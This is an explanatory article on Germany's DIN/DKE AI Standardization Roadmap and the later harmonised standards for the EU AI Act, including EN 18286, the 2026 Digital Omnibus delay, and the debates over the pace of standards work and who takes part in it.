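DIN had a committee on artificial intelligence but no plan for the subject when the federal government pushed for one. The government's AI strategy of November 2018 had twelve fields of action, one of which, "Setting Standards", provided for a joint project with DIN.

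The project began on 1 August 2019, when DIN and the economics ministry founded an 18-person steering group headed by Wahlster. Winterhalter was a member, along with people from IBM, Bosch, Siemens, the labour ministry and several associations. In DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019), the ministry's representative, Stefan Schnorr, said the government had initiated the Roadmap, while DIN gave it "top priority". Winterhalter asked for a clear overview of where standards could better support the use of AI. He said the Roadmap would help "to ensure the quality of AI moving forward".

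More than 300 people came to the kick-off in Berlin that October. Seven working groups then spent about a year on the text, and DIN and DKE published it in November 2020 with Wahlster and Winterhalter named as publishers. Some 300 experts had taken part, 185 of them as authors. They identified over 70 needs for standards, and the steering group and the heads of the working groups agreed on five main recommendations:

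- Standardise data reference models, so that AI systems from different companies can exchange data.
- Write one basic security standard for all AI, which would bring together existing IT security standards and tests and add what is specific to AI.
- Design a quick first check of whether a system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values at all. A program that sorts screws could pass it and need no further ethical review, but one that ranks job applicants could not.
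- Start a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop reproducible tests of reliability, robustness and safety as a basis for certification.
- Study real applications to find out which standards they need.

In their foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter wanted AI systems to be explainable and robust and to respect European values such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. They also expected standards to bring research into German companies faster and to open foreign markets, especially to medium-sized firms and start-ups. If buyers abroad can trust that these properties have been tested, "AI made in Germany" becomes a selling point.

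The weak spot in this argument is testing, as the two men acknowledged when they wrote that much research was still needed on quality measures and test profiles for certifying AI. A committee can hardly standardise a good test of robustness before researchers have developed one.

Work on the second edition began on 20 January 2022 with an online event for around 600 participants, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI* (2022). The Commission had already proposed the AI Act, so the experts could expect some of the standards they called for to have legal effect. More than 570 experts worked on DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which came out that December, again with Wahlster and Winterhalter as publishers. The new edition added financial services, energy and the environment, and the effects of AI on work and organisations to the subjects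 of the first.

The second edition has six main recommendations. The first is a general programme for assessing and certifying trustworthy AI, which takes up the earlier "Trusted AI" idea. The experts also wanted shared data infrastructure with standards for data quality, and they asked developers to treat people as part of the system throughout its life. For medicine, they called for specifications for assessing systems that keep learning, because these may no longer behave as they did when an inspector approved them. For mobility, they asked for best practices to make AI secure. The last recommendation is for common data standards and modelling techniques that make AI systems more efficient and sustainable.

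In their second foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter put more emphasis on the economy. They argue that standards and certification give companies legal certainty and make investments safer. They also hope that standardisation will make the often critical public debate about AI risks more objective, so that managers invest more. They now attribute the lack of trust partly to the public and managers worrying too much, whereas in their first foreword an AI system had to earn trust by being explainable and fair.

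Some of the second foreword is promotional. The two men write of a "golden age" for German AI researchers and call Germany the clear leader in industrial AI, but give no measurements. The institutes that the government's AI strategy supported included Wahlster's, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Both men signed both forewords, so it is impossible to tell which passages Winterhalter wrote, even those about factory robots.

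### What followed from it

DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) reports results up to 22 April 2024. DIN counted 122 needs for action, apparently the 116 in the Roadmap plus the six main recommendations. Of these, 85 were for standards committees, 18 for researchers and nine for legislators.

DIN had set up a committee on AI in medicine and health care. Other groups were working on DIN SPECs, specifications that a smaller group can write faster than a full standard. Their subjects included the fairness of AI in finance, tools for testing AI, and how to express the uncertainty of machine-learning results. User groups also dealt with transparency in neural networks and with foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots.

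By the same date, the Roadmap had brought 247 AI specialists into standards work, but only 63 of them had joined standards committees. The other 184 had joined working groups such as those for DIN SPECs or user groups, which require less commitment but have less say over a German position abroad.

DIN also counts international projects among the results. One is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, a standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. It fits the Roadmap's call for certification, but ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee wrote it with experts from many countries, and it might well have appeared without a German roadmap.

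The link to the AI Act is similarly loose. The second edition was meant to identify the standards that the Act would need, according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*. The European committee JTC 21 is writing standards on data quality and conformity assessment, which the German experts had asked for, but the Commission would have had to request such standards anyway because the Act sets requirements on these subjects.

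### The standards for the AI Act

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

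In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their reasons included the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

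The amendment removes machinery, the field Winterhalter came from, from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards for AI in machines exist, robot manufacturers may rely on the relevant standards for the AI Act.

Only one of those, EN 18286, had legal effect by late October 2026. It deals with the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, and covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that sells recruitment software, for instance, would have to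 settle who may approve a change to the model and what records to keep of it.

EN 18286 helps a provider meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but the recruitment company still has no harmonised standard for how a person should oversee its software or how to check the data behind it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything".

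Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, reports that as of July, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more. Several of the published documents are technical reports, and one sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists should have. The drafts in progress included those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets, which are central to the Act's requirements.

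Time is short even with the new dates. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the risk management standard by the end of August 2027 for it to have legal effect on 2 December, and companies would then have no time to adjust to the final version.

The risk management draft also shows how much AI standards differ from the simple limit value in the safety guard example. A provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. Two makers of recruitment software could therefore follow the same standard and accept different rates of wrongly rejected applicants, if each could justify its criteria. Design software could check whether a provider has set such criteria, but not whether they are good enough.

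None of this work is aimed at the general-purpose models behind chatbots. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It refers their providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Too slow, too European, too few outsiders

German digital companies were complaining about the standards well before the law changed. In 2025 their association, Bitkom, which has more than 2,200 members, published *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*. Bitkom argued that the work was too slow, that many drafts were too detailed, and that "homegrown European standards" would make it harder for companies to sell the same product worldwide.

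Bitkom asked for at least 24 more months for both groups of high-risk systems, but companies got 16 months for one and 12 for the other. Bitkom also wanted JTC 21 to cut the number of projects and build on international standards that companies already use, such as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 31000 for risk management. A company that could extend its existing system would save a lot of work, and some 1.25 million sites around the world have an ISO 9001 certificate.

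According to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts suitable international standards but must also support European law and values. The committee acted on the second requirement in 2024, when it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the particular European context, as reported in the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

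JTC 21 has a good case on risk management. ISO 31000 helps an organisation manage the risks it faces itself, a purpose the European draft expressly excludes. If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, its own risk is that a borrower does not repay. The AI Act is meant to protect applicants whom the system unfairly turns down, which may cost the bank almost nothing. A company can handle both risks in one management system, as Bitkom would like, but the international standard alone would not require it to look for harm to the applicants.

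Bitkom's complaint about the number of projects is harder to answer. JTC 21's list in July 2026 included projects on the environmental impact of AI and on guidance for training organisations in AI ethics, while most of the standards for the Act were unfinished. These projects may be worthwhile, but they probably compete with those standards for some of the same volunteers.

Civil-society groups have the opposite worry, that companies have too much influence on the text. Civic Coding found few such groups in AI standardisation apart from the official European representatives of consumers, workers and environmental interests. Companies, especially international technology firms, dominated the work. Civic Coding gave no head count, but its explanation is plausible. Reaching consensus takes a lot of time, and many charities lack the money and specialists for it. Often they don't know how the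 procedure works or why it matters. Those that do take part can have a large effect, because the committees work by consensus.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection. JTC 21's work also has a newsletter on inclusiveness. But projects in progress are confidential, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details to their national standards body. A small charity may therefore have to join before it can tell whether taking part is worth the effort.

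The dispute over openness has since reached the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission, rather than CEN and CENELEC, for more transparency in the development of the AI standards, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.
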